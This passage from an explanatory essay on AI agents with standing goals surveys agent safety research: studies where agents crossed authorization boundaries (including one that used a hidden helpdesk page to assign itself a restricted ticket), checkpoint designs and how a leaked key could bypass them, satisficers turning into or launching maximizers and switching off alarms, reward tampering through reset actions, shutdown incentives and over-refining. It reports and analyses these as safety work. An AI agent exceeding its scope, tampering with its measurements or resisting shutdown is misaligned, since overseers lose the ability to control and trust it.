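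The pattern within a run resembles the website agent's path. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut and an authorised route. Agents usually collected unauthorised data in the early to middle part of a run. They went beyond the requested objective, or continued past the intended time, mostly in the second half. The most capable models crossed a boundary in 43 to 61 percent of runs, although at least one model had completed 86 percent of the tasks analysed without doing so. The tasks were built to tempt agents, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. Each run took place within one session, so the study can't show whether agents go further across sessions.

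More capable models crossed more boundaries in the test by Cao and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found no relation between completing tasks and exceeding authority. The results may differ because the first test included weaker models. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a boundary in only 3 percent of runs in that test and completed only 27 percent of tasks, while all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested completed most of theirs.

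### When nothing authorised will work

Sometimes an agent has no authorised way to keep X true. If the reporting team's database is down, the website agent can't bring the site back by restarting its own server. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 30 security tasks in which the agent had to recover a secret code. In one, the agent had an ordinary account at a helpdesk and had to check whether that account could read a restricted ticket. The instructions prohibited changing who owned any ticket. The account couldn't open the ticket, but a hidden page let the agent assign the ticket to itself and read the code.

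Eight models attempted every task three times without a scope limit and six times with one, for 2,160 runs. Success in the runs without a limit measured a model's ability to do the task. In the runs with a limit, submitting the code proved that the model had breached it, because there was no other way to get the code. A language model checked the remaining records for breaches that hadn't led to a submitted code.

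| Model | Success without a limit | Runs within scope under a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

The submitted codes proved 227 breaches in the 1,440 runs with a limit, and the language model flagged 331 more. A human expert who checked a sample agreed with 72 percent of the model's findings and found no breach that it had missed. If that rate holds for all 331, agents left their scope in about 32 percent of these runs. In 46 cases the agent obtained the code but never submitted it, so a company that looked only at results would have missed them.

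Caldwell and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for tasks that also have an authorised solution. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* likewise took far more shortcuts when the official route was blocked. An agent with a finite task can hand it back unfinished. An agent with a standing goal has an incentive to exceed its scope until someone else fixes the problem, and over the years it will probably meet many problems it has no authorised way to solve. Both points about standing goals are inferences, since every task in *ScopeBench* was finite.

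### Checking each subgoal before it takes effect

Penalties for side effects and training for restraint are meant to change what the agent tries to do. A company can also add a checkpoint that reviews the agent's plans before it acts on them. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a checkpoint that treats every new subgoal as a request for authority.

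The principal first approves a contract. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, any outstanding obligations and the condition that completes the job. When the agent wants to add or change a subgoal, it submits the subgoal in a structured form, and a separate program checks that:

- the subgoal belongs to this contract and uses the current rules and current information;
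- every sequence of actions it could lead to is one that the contract and the larger goal above it already permit;
- none of these sequences passes through a forbidden state;
- its resources stay within the limits of both, and it drops no obligation;
- completing it, together with any remaining work, really completes the larger goal, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

If any check fails, the subgoal doesn't take effect. If the program can't decide, the subgoal is also blocked for the time being. The agent's explanation of why it needs the subgoal doesn't count. A second check takes place just before each action, in case the rules or the situation have changed.

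The program has to look at whole sequences of actions because permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent is allowed to select a new version of some software and to direct customers to the selected version, but it must not direct them to a version that nobody has reviewed. A simple list of permitted actions allows both steps even without a review in between.

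Zhu and Wang tested the design on 48 pairs of cases, each with an acceptable plan and one that had drifted beyond the contract. A simple list let 33 of the 48 drifted plans reach a forbidden state. A check on whole sequences of actions prevented all of these but still completed 11 drifted plans, mostly because they used extra resources or relied on outdated approvals. The full design stopped all 48 drifted plans and completed all 48 acceptable ones. This shows that the program does what its designers intended, but not that an agent could work productively under it, since the cases came from a prepared list and not from a language model making its own plans.

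They also prove that no protected action can break the contract, under several assumptions. Every such action must pass through the checkpoint, and the system must carry out exactly the action the program checked. The model of what actions do must cover everything that can happen, the listed sequences must include everything a subgoal might lead to, and the program must apply its checks correctly. Approvals, rule changes and actions must happen in a definite order, so that no action is carried out on an old approval. The initial contract must be sound, and there must be only one principal and one contract.

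The PocketOS incident shows how the first assumption can fail. A key left in the code can give an agent a route to the database that bypasses the checkpoint. The assumption of a single principal is a problem for the website agent, because the reporting team has its own authority over the report. The design doesn't allow two separate grants of authority to be combined, so the agent couldn't move the report even with the reporting team's agreement, unless the company approved a new contract that allowed it.

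A standing goal doesn't fit the design as it is. The tested version authorises only finite plans of at most 64 actions, and the goal "Keep the booking website available" has no condition that completes it. The company could instead approve a separate contract for each repair. Under a contract for one night's work on the database, the agent could have cleared the blocked queries, but its authority to use the password would have ended with the repair.

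## Accepting good enough

A contract limits what an agent may do, but not how hard it tries within those limits. The company could also look for an agent that stops improving the website once the site is reliable enough. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that has to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, even though more work could make it very slightly more certain that the car is pink. Having little impact is a different property, because an agent built to minimize its side effects might go to extremes to remove the last trace of them. The article therefore recommends that agents have both properties.

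The best-known version of this idea is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives the standard rule. While every option's average result is below a set aspiration level, the agent tries options at random. Once it finds one above that level, it stops searching and keeps choosing that option. The paper's example is an animal that has to eat about once every two days to survive, so it can settle for any feeding ground where it finds food at least half the time.

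This rule works even if the job never ends. The website agent could keep its present server for years and look for another only when average availability fell below the acceptable level.

### Three meanings of "good enough"

Suppose the company wants 99.9 percent availability each month. In a good month the site reaches 99.95 percent, and in a bad month only 99 percent. A programmer could build "good enough" into the agent in three ways:

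- A capped agent scores each month by its availability, but anything above 99.9 percent counts as 99.9. It maximizes the expected score.
- A target agent maximizes the chance of a good month.
- A threshold agent accepts any plan that gives at least a 95 percent chance of a good month.

The table compares four plans.

| Plan | Expected capped score | Chance of a good month | Passes the 95 percent threshold |
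|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the site alone | 99.810 | 90% | No |
| Clear the disk every week | 99.864 | 96% | Yes |
| Add a second server | 99.891 | 99% | Yes |
| Take over the reporting team's database | 99.899 | 99.9% | Yes |

The capped agent and the target agent still gain by making failure less likely, as the broomstick does with its cauldron, so both take over the database. Only the threshold agent can clear the disk every week and do nothing more.

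If a goal has no upper limit, a threshold on the chance of success is safer than one on the expected amount. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that is content with an expected nine paperclips. A commenter points out that this agent would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The website agent can't offset near-certain failure with a tiny chance of an enormous result, because availability never exceeds 100 percent.

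### Harmful plans that pass

The threshold agent may still take over the database, since that plan also meets the threshold. According to Arbital, a threshold permits mild optimization but doesn't rule out extreme solutions.

If the agent picks at random among the plans that pass, its plan will probably have any feature that most of them share. For example, when 20 plans pass and 18 of them give the agent wider access to the company's systems, it has a 90 percent chance of getting wider access. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies the counting arguments about power to several rules for choosing, including a random draw from the top fraction of a list of options that all start out equally likely.

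If the agent instead takes the first plan that passes, the company can make it consider "leave the site alone" first, then small repairs, then larger changes. This is easy in a program that works through a fixed list, but harder with a language model, which comes up with its own plans in an order nobody has set.

The company may also set the threshold too high. At 99.5 percent, the takeover is the only plan in the table that passes. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi note that satisficing turns into optimizing when the threshold, or aspiration level, lies between the best option and the second best. If the threshold is above every option, the agent never stops searching.

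The company can't easily avoid this mistake, because it doesn't know in advance which plans the agent will find. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate beforehand the point where further optimization starts to do harm, and they conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. If they are right, the company can't reliably place the limit just below that point. It would do better to choose a modest threshold and let the agent report when no approved plan meets it.

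### Becoming or building a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer in charge. If the satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets the threshold, it can also meet it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the details to its new self. This may be less work for an agent that can edit its own program.

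One commenter objects that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already meets its target. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximizer is certain to meet the target, whereas remaining a satisficer may not be. Another commenter gives an example in which remaining a satisficer falls short. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If Sally loses a coin toss, the prize is eight paperclips. If Sally wins, the host offers nine, and then ten if Sally turns down the nine. Sally knows that a satisficer will accept the nine, so the expected number before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten, which raises the expected number to nine, so Sally has to become a maximizer to meet the target.

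Sally has this problem only because a satisficer judges each move separately. An agent that chose a whole strategy at the start could include turning down the nine and still settle for any strategy that passes. This matters for a standing goal, because later results often depend on earlier choices. If the website agent settles for a nearly full disk in June because June's target is safe, it may have no acceptable way to meet July's.

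Armstrong also tried to define an agent whose expected utility must never fall below the threshold, but couldn't make it work. Such an agent can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it meets the threshold, so that no new information lowers its estimate. A website agent with this rule might turn off its own alarms, so the company should check availability with logs that the agent can't change.

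Preventing the agent from editing its own program isn't enough either, because it could build a maximizer instead. For example, it might start a helper with the instruction "make the site as available as possible". The agent would then meet its target with little effort, but the helper might keep going long afterward.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also of other ways. The company could prohibit plans that start other agents, but the boundary is hard to draw because many ordinary steps add some optimization. Arbital's example is building a thermostat, which forces part of the world to a particular temperature. Arbital makes an exception for an agent whose every step runs on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs to repair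 a server doesn't qualify.

### Drawing from what people would do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative. According to *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her work, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction.

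Suppose that when the website is slow, the company's engineers restart the server 60 percent of the time, clear the disk 30 percent, add a second server 9.9 percent and take over the reporting team's database 0.1 percent. If each action has higher expected utility than the one before it, a maximizer always takes over the database. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 draws from the top 10 percent, made up of the 0.1 percent for the takeover and the 9.9 percent for the second server. It therefore takes over the database 1 percent of the time and adds a server 99 percent of the time.

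The takeover is ten times as likely as it is with the engineers, and it can't be more likely than that. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the general rule: if D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

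expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

This limit on harm holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, which is the main attraction of the design. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit achieves higher expected utility.

Quantilizing also partly answers Armstrong. Engineers almost never respond to a slow website by building a powerful maximizer, so a quantilizer based on them would almost never do so either. But the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the engineers took over other teams' databases 10 percent of the time, the quantilizer in the example would do so every time.

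*Explained simply*, a forum discussion of quantilizers, mentions an easier and almost equally good method of drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best. With ten draws, no action is more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. A company could try this with a language model that imitates its engineers. The discussion also notes that developers already penalize language models in training for moving too far from an earlier version of themselves, but it describes Taylor's optimality proof as more important than this general idea.

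Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the agent was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at what the designer wanted in all three tasks. Compared with an agent that imitated people, they did clearly better only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also shows that the guarantee is useful when the stated score, if anything, overestimates true performance. If the score may underestimate it, imitating people or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee.

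### Quantilizing every day

The 1/q limit applies to a single draw, but an agent with a standing goal has to keep acting, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful change takes five steps, and engineers have a 1 in 100 chance of taking each one, regardless of the steps before it. Their chance of completing all five is 1 in 10 billion. With q at 0.1, a quantilizer's chance can be as high as 1 in 10 for each step and 1 in 100,000 for all five, which is 100,000 times the engineers' rate.

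When the agent quantilizes separately at each of k steps, the factor can grow to (1/q)ᵏ. After 30 daily choices with q at 0.1, it can reach 10³⁰, and the limit no longer rules out anything an engineer might conceivably do.

The factor grows only if the harm depends on a combination of steps. If each day's harm depends on that day's action alone, and the engineers face the same choices each day, the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the engineers' total, however long the job lasts. The website agent went from restarting a server to changing the reporting team's schedule through a combination of steps, each of which made the next one easier.

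The company could keep the overall factor at 10 by raising q to about 0.994 for each of the 365 daily choices. The agent would then discard only the worst 0.6 percent of the engineers' actions each day, so it would do little better than if it imitated the engineers.

Another solution is to draw a whole policy once and follow it from then on. The factor then stays at 1/q, but someone needs a base distribution over complete policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analyse a simple version for jobs without an end. In their model, some states are corrupt, meaning that the reward the agent observes there differs from the true one. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If enough states offer high rewards and at most 0.1 percent are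 corrupt, its long-run average reward is at most about 0.06 below that of a fully informed agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tested this on a grid of 25 cells. One cell was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and four cells had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, an ordinary learning agent had an average true reward of 0.01, because it spent nearly all its time in the corrupt cell. The quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on how high a reward they required. When only one cell had a true reward of 0.9, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38.

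Results varied widely between runs, presumably because an agent that picked the corrupt cell stayed in it. In a job without end, one unlucky pick can therefore do harm indefinitely. The exploration would also be unacceptable on a live website, where the agent might enter a state in which the database has been lost. Everitt and colleagues extend the design to jobs in which the agent can't stay in one good state, but they say that version is impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

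Arbital also points out that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable under the base distribution, a quantilizer will probably not achieve them. A company whose engineers have never kept the site up for a whole year shouldn't expect a quantilizer based on their behavior to do so often.

### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a goal that doesn't involve maximizing anything. The user specifies an aspiration set, which is the set of expected totals that count as acceptable. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to such agents, starts with the simplest case, in which the expected value of one quantity must equal a target.

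For a single quantity, the aspiration set is a range, and the method works as follows:

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the job to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state and after each action.
2. It picks an action by any rule it likes and shifts the aspiration range just far enough to fit what it can reach after that action. It shrinks the range if necessary.
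3. If the shifted range is too high, the agent also picks an action whose range is lower, and vice versa. It then chooses between the two actions at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the original range.
4. Once it sees the result, it calculates a range for the rest of the job and starts again from step 2.

Suppose the company asks the website agent to keep this month's expected outages between 20 and 40 minutes. If the agent leaves the site alone tonight, it can reach any expected total from 50 to 90 minutes, so the shifted range is 50 to 70. If it adds a server, it can reach 10 to 30 minutes. The agent leaves the site alone with a probability of 0.25 and adds a server with a probability of 0.75. Weighted by these probabilities, the two ranges average to the requested 20 to 40 minutes.

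The guarantee therefore applies to the average across all possible outcomes. In this example, the agent has a one-in-four chance of aiming for 50 to 70 minutes of outages, and the actual outages may last even longer. The company could instead put probabilities in the aspiration set, such as at least a 95 percent chance of meeting the availability target and at most a 1 percent chance of changing another team's systems. This goal would resemble the threshold agent's, with a limit on one kind of harm.

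Many actions are compatible with the aspiration, so the agent can choose among them cautiously. Dima and colleagues suggest that it could prefer actions that have few side effects, are close to what people usually do, or make the total less variable. It could also avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether on purpose or because of a fault. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria and say the agent should instead favour cautious actions but still choose partly at random, since a random acceptable action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

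An agent with this design also avoids maximizing in some situations where a satisficer might still do it. A user can start with an ordinary threshold, such as "at least 43,157 minutes of availability", which sets no upper limit on the total. As the range shifts and shrinks during the job, its upper end may then fall below the maximum the agent could reach.

However, Dima and colleagues prove their guarantee only for finite processes without cycles. In such a process, the agent can never return to a state it has left, and the job has to end so that there is a point from which to work backwards. The website agent's job has no end, and every successful restart may return the site to a state it has been in before.

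The company could treat each month as a separate job and include the date in each state's description, which would remove the cycles. But an agent that planned only for June would have no reason to leave the disk in good condition for July, unless the aspiration set covered that too. Dima and colleagues also mention an earlier learning method that aims for a range of discounted totals, which stay finite in an endless job but give little weight to distant failures. The method also learns slowly, and may need a hundred times as much training to cut its error tenfold.

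### An error budget

Reliability engineers decide whether a service is good enough by using an error budget, which is the amount of downtime its target allows. A target of 99.9 percent availability allows 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. An agent maintaining the service may leave it alone as long as enough of the budget remains.

Suppose outages last ten minutes each and happen at random, about 1.5 times a month. The budget covers at most four outages. The site has a 98.1 percent chance of staying within budget if the agent makes no improvements. A threshold agent that requires 95 percent can therefore restart the site after each outage and otherwise do nothing.

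The earlier pressure returns if the agent maximizes its chance of staying within budget. The table shows what the agent gains by halving the number of outages.

| Expected outages in a month | Chance of staying within budget |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.89% |
| 0.375 | 99.995% |

The chance of meeting the goal never reaches 100 percent, so a maximizer that faces no penalty for effort never stops trying to raise it. It treats unspent minutes of allowed downtime as protection against further outages, not as a reason to stop.

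The same thing can happen if the company specifies a percentile, for example by asking the agent to make availability as high as possible in all but the worst 5 percent of months. Gilbert, Weng and Xu note in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) that web companies often use such measures for quality of service. They show that optimizing a percentile amounts to solving a series of problems in which the agent maximizes expected utility with a target. The company would therefore get a maximizer, even though its request sounds as if it tolerates bad months.

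A threshold works less well after a bad start. If four outages happen in the first ten days, only 3.2 minutes of the budget are left, and one more outage will exceed it. At the usual rate, the chance of getting through the other 20 days without an outage is 37 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the agent would have to make outages about 20 times rarer. That would take drastic measures, even though the agent could meet the same threshold on the first day of the month by doing nothing.

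After a fifth outage, the site has missed the month's target. An agent whose only goal was that target would have no reason to restart the site before the next month, just as an agent told to "never fail" would have no reason to restart it after the first outage. The company should therefore require repairs regardless of how much of the budget is left, and use the budget only to decide whether the site needs improvements. If no approved improvement can bring the chance of meeting the target back to 95 percent, the agent should report this and accept that the site may miss that month's target.

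## Rewards that stop at a set point

An error budget defines when the site is reliable enough, but it doesn't limit the resources the agent collects to keep it that way. An agent told to hold at least 50 units of hosting credit may hold 500. A set point is a target value, and being either above or below it counts as worse. If the set point for credit is 50, an agent with 500 units scores badly.

Set points suit things the company can have too much of, such as credit or servers, but they suit availability less well. If the set point were 99.9 percent for a 30-day month, an agent on course for 99.95 percent would improve its score by taking the site offline for about 22 minutes.

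### Reward as a fall in drive

Homeostasis is the regulation of an internal condition, such as body temperature, around a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward that a learning agent can maximize. In their model, an animal has several internal needs, each with a current level and a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the levels are from their set points. The reward for each step is the fall in drive:

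rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Food therefore rewards a hungry animal but punishes one that has already eaten enough.

Suppose the website agent has only one need, hosting credit, with a set point of 50 units. The drive is how far the credit is from 50. The agent starts with 44 units, so the drive is 6.

| Step | Credit afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds 4 units | 48 | 2 | 4 |
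| A hosting bill takes 3 units | 45 | 5 | −3 |
| The agent adds 5 units | 50 | 0 | 5 |

The rewards add up to 6, which is the drive at the start. Over any number of steps T, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The drive can't be negative, so the total is at most D₀. If the agent had added 12 units in the last step, it would have ended with 57 units, a drive of 7 and a total reward of −1.

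This bound removes a reason for the agent to create unnecessary work. If the company gave the agent a point for every repair, the agent could keep earning points by breaking the server and restarting it. Under the homeostatic reward, the agent loses as many points by breaking the server as it gains by repairing it, and the loss counts slightly more if the agent discounts later rewards.

With a discount factor γ, the total over an endless job is

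D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This is still at most D₀. Keramati and Gutkin use the same cancellation to prove that maximizing discounted reward is equivalent to minimizing discounted deviation. Without discounting, only the first and last drives count, so an agent loses nothing by delaying a correction by a day.

The reward can also produce proactive maintenance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, animals received a warning signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days as the animals learned to warm up in advance. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward also learned to warm up in advance.

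### What a shutdown costs

When every good day earns a point, a patient agent loses far more from a permanent shutdown than an impatient one does. With the homeostatic reward, the loss is the same whatever the agent's discount factor. Suppose the credit is at its set point, and a shutdown would leave it 20 units off for good. The agent would lose 20 points when the credit moved and nothing afterwards, so a one-off penalty of 25 points for avoiding shutdown would outweigh the loss for patient and impatient agents alike.

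Without such a penalty, patience matters as much as before. If the credit is 20 units off for one day and then recovers, the agent loses 2 points with a γ of 0.9 but only 0.02 with a γ of 0.999. The patient agent would still accept hundreds of such days to prevent one permanent deviation.

Both calculations assume that deviations continue to count after the agent stops. If the programmer ends the score at shutdown, an agent at its set point can gain at most zero by continuing to run, and any fluctuation would lower its total, so it might prefer to be shut down. These conclusions follow from the formula, but none of the experiments below included a shutdown.

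### The case for set points

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* that set points make agents safer. An agent that treats too much food as just as harmful as too little has no reason to be greedy. Bounded goals also lower the stakes, which reduces the incentive for extreme actions. An agent with several needs has to balance them, because eating doesn't make up for a lack of water.

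The shape of the drive can encourage this balance. Suppose the drive is the sum of the squared deviations, and the credit is 5 units from its set point while the number of spare servers is 1 off. Moving the credit one unit closer reduces its squared deviation from 25 to 16, which lowers the drive by 9. Correcting the number of servers lowers the drive by only 1, so the agent gains more by working on the credit first. Squaring also makes one large deviation worse than several small ones with the same sum.

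The argument about greed holds for any quantity that has a set point. An agent that only tries never to run out of credit always gains a little by adding to its reserve, but an agent with a set point of 50 units lowers its score by adding a 51st. However, the company has to list every quantity it wants to limit. An agent with exactly 50 units of credit could still collect passwords or start helpers if the drive included neither.

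### How well agents hold a set point

Pihlakas built a set of 25-cell grid worlds to test whether agents can learn such goals. Each test lasts 400 steps. In one world, the agent scores points for eating. In another, it also loses points when it has eaten too little or too much, and a third adds the same rules for drinking. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard learning methods for about a million steps each, and compared them with an agent that moves at random, a language model and a simple program of handwritten rules. The table gives average scores.

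| Agent | Unlimited food | Food with a set point | Food and drink with set points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Best trained agent | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The best trained agents did almost as well as the handwritten rules when more food was always better, but no better than random moves when food had a set point. The rules show that a positive score was possible, so the agents failed to learn the rewarded behavior. When Pihlakas kept the layout of the world fixed, the best agent improved only to −72.91. The language model had one trial in each world, which is too few to say much about it.

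*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models more directly by removing the grid. At each of 100 steps, the model read the current level of a need and replied with the amount to add. The level also changed at random. If the level was more than 10 units from the target of 100, the model lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. The model gained one point for each unit it added. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten games of every version.

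Both models mostly kept a single need near its target, but with two independent needs, both sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one game, GPT-4o mini held both needs steady for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it finished 227 units too high. In another, it added more and more until the level was 10,984 units above the target. At that step it earned 325 points for what it added and lost 109,840 for the excess.

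The models could have slowed the growth of the excess by adding nothing. They waited when they had only one need, so they seem to have been able to treat waiting as an option. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that a model may continue the pattern of its own earlier replies instead of responding to the current level. If so, an agent that starts each run without a long record of its past actions might do better. The paper gives examples of failures but no overall rate, and both models date from 2024, so the results are more a warning about long jobs than an estimate of how current agents behave.

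Other training methods can teach an agent to aim for a target. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent that could reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong. Their method gives the agent a running record of its past rewards, so it can track how far it is from the target.

That record is harder to use in a task that never ends. At each step the agent divides it by γ to keep old rewards comparable with new ones. With a γ of 0.99, an early shortfall of one point grows to about 23,000 points after 1,000 steps. The agent could hardly make up for it by then, because the target applies to the discounted total.

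For a simple quantity such as hosting credit, the company may not need a learning agent. It could use a few fixed rules to top up the account and call the language model only when those rules fail.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bound on the reward protects it from cheating by limiting how much an agent can gain that way. The agent has a simple task: pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to one point, and the sooner the agent gets there, the more it earns.

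Metoyer added a homeostatic reward to help the agent learn. The agent had three needs: to see new parts of the world, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the drive was the sum of their squares, which was 0.75 at the start. In some training runs, the agent also had an action that reset all three needs to zero without meeting them.

Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which required unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they learned to solve it in all 20 runs without the action and in none of the 20 with it.

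Cheating did not earn the highest possible reward. The homeostatic reward cannot total more than the starting drive, with or without resets, so a run that fails the task earns at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the key-and-door task and found a solution worth at least 1.46 for each. The best solutions used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

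The problem was therefore in the learning. Training improves an agent gradually from its own experience and may never find the reward's optimum, which is the behaviour that earns the most. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically early in training, but it hardly ever learned to do so reliably, and its choices remained close to random.

Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that an agent moving at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. This keeps its needs low and earns it nearly all the homeostatic reward, so the reward no longer guides it towards the key and the door. Each press also brings an immediate reward, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare and may have little effect among the others.

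Penalizing the reset solved the problem. The table shows the results of 20 training runs at each penalty size, all using one setting for how fast the needs grow.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that learned the task | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 | 82% |
| No reset action | 20 | 90% |

Metoyer had predicted that only about three runs would succeed with a reset penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which may explain the jump between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, agents learned more slowly than they did without the reset action.

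The bound also didn't always prevent agents from making work for themselves. Under one training setting, agents in 18 of 20 runs repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again when their needs grew quickly, though solving the task would have earned them more. Under another, none did so with the homeostatic reward, while all 20 did when Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for each pick-up. In the second task, agents stopped doing this during training. The bound can help, but its effect depends on the task and the details of training.

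### When the measure is the whole goal

Metoyer's agents had a reason to solve the task because reaching the goal earned more reward than they could get from resets. An agent with a standing goal may have no such separate reward. If the website agent's score depends only on the measured level of credit, and it can change the measurement, its best policy may be to fix the reading at 50 and ignore the account. The optimal policy itself would then be flawed, in addition to the problems with learning. This is an inference from the formula, since both of Metoyer's tasks end.

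Where an agent settles depends on how it measures the quantity it maintains. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. They suggest that the brain estimates the value of water from its taste and feel before the body has absorbed it. In their simulations, an agent that overvalued tasty food settled above its set point. Likewise, a website agent with a set point of 50 units of credit will hold 60 if its gauge reads 10 units too low.

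This is another reason to keep the measurement of X out of the agent's reach. If the agent needs some access, such as to restart a faulty monitor, the company could penalize each restart, as Metoyer did for resets. But it can penalize only the interference it notices, and a penalty that deters tampering may also discourage the agent from repairing a broken monitor.

### Holding X exactly on target

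Even with an accurate measure, a set point doesn't limit how hard the agent tries to reach it, because the reward formula has no term for effort. Suppose the credit starts at 50 units and then misses the set point by an average of one unit a day. Over an endless job, this loses the agent one point in total, whatever its discount factor. Halving the average deviation gains the agent half a point, halving it again gains a quarter of a point, and so on. With no penalty for effort, the agent always has a reason to make the credit steadier. It might check the account every second or interfere with the billing system.

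A one-off penalty for each improvement eventually stops the agent here too, but a daily penalty is harder to set. A penalty of 0.01 points a day adds up to a discounted total of 0.1 if γ is 0.9, but 10 if γ is 0.999. With γ at 0.999, the agent would rather leave the credit 5 units off target forever than incur the penalty. A programmer who adds a daily penalty to a homeostatic reward has to match it to the discount factor, or the agent may fail to do its job.

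The company can also ignore deviations within a band around the set point, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose did. This removes the reward for precision within the band, but the agent still gains by making the credit less likely to leave it, just as a maximizer does with any threshold. Suppose the credit varies around 50 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units, and the band extends 10 units each way. The credit is then outside the band 4.6 percent of the time. If the agent halves the variation, this falls to 0.006 percent, and the agent can gain almost nothing by reducing it further. A wide band and a small penalty for effort should therefore work well together.

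Language models may keep working after they reach a target, even when further work uses more resources. *SimulCost* (2026) tested models on setting up physics simulations, where finer settings give more precise results but use more computing time. Experts who read the records found that some models reached the required precision early but kept searching for the "optimal solution", although the instructions said that every attempt added to the total computing time. Others chose settings far finer than the task needed, and some stopped before they had found a solution that used less computing time. These tasks were finite, but an agent with a standing goal and the same habit of over-refining could continue for as long as it ran.

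A set point can also give the agent a reason to undo changes that the company wants. Suppose an engineer adds 200 units of credit before a busy holiday. An agent that only had to avoid running out would keep the credit, but one with a set point of 50 has a reason to move the excess out of the account. The engineer would have to change the set point first, and the agent should not be able to change it back.

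## Splitting upkeep into tasks that end

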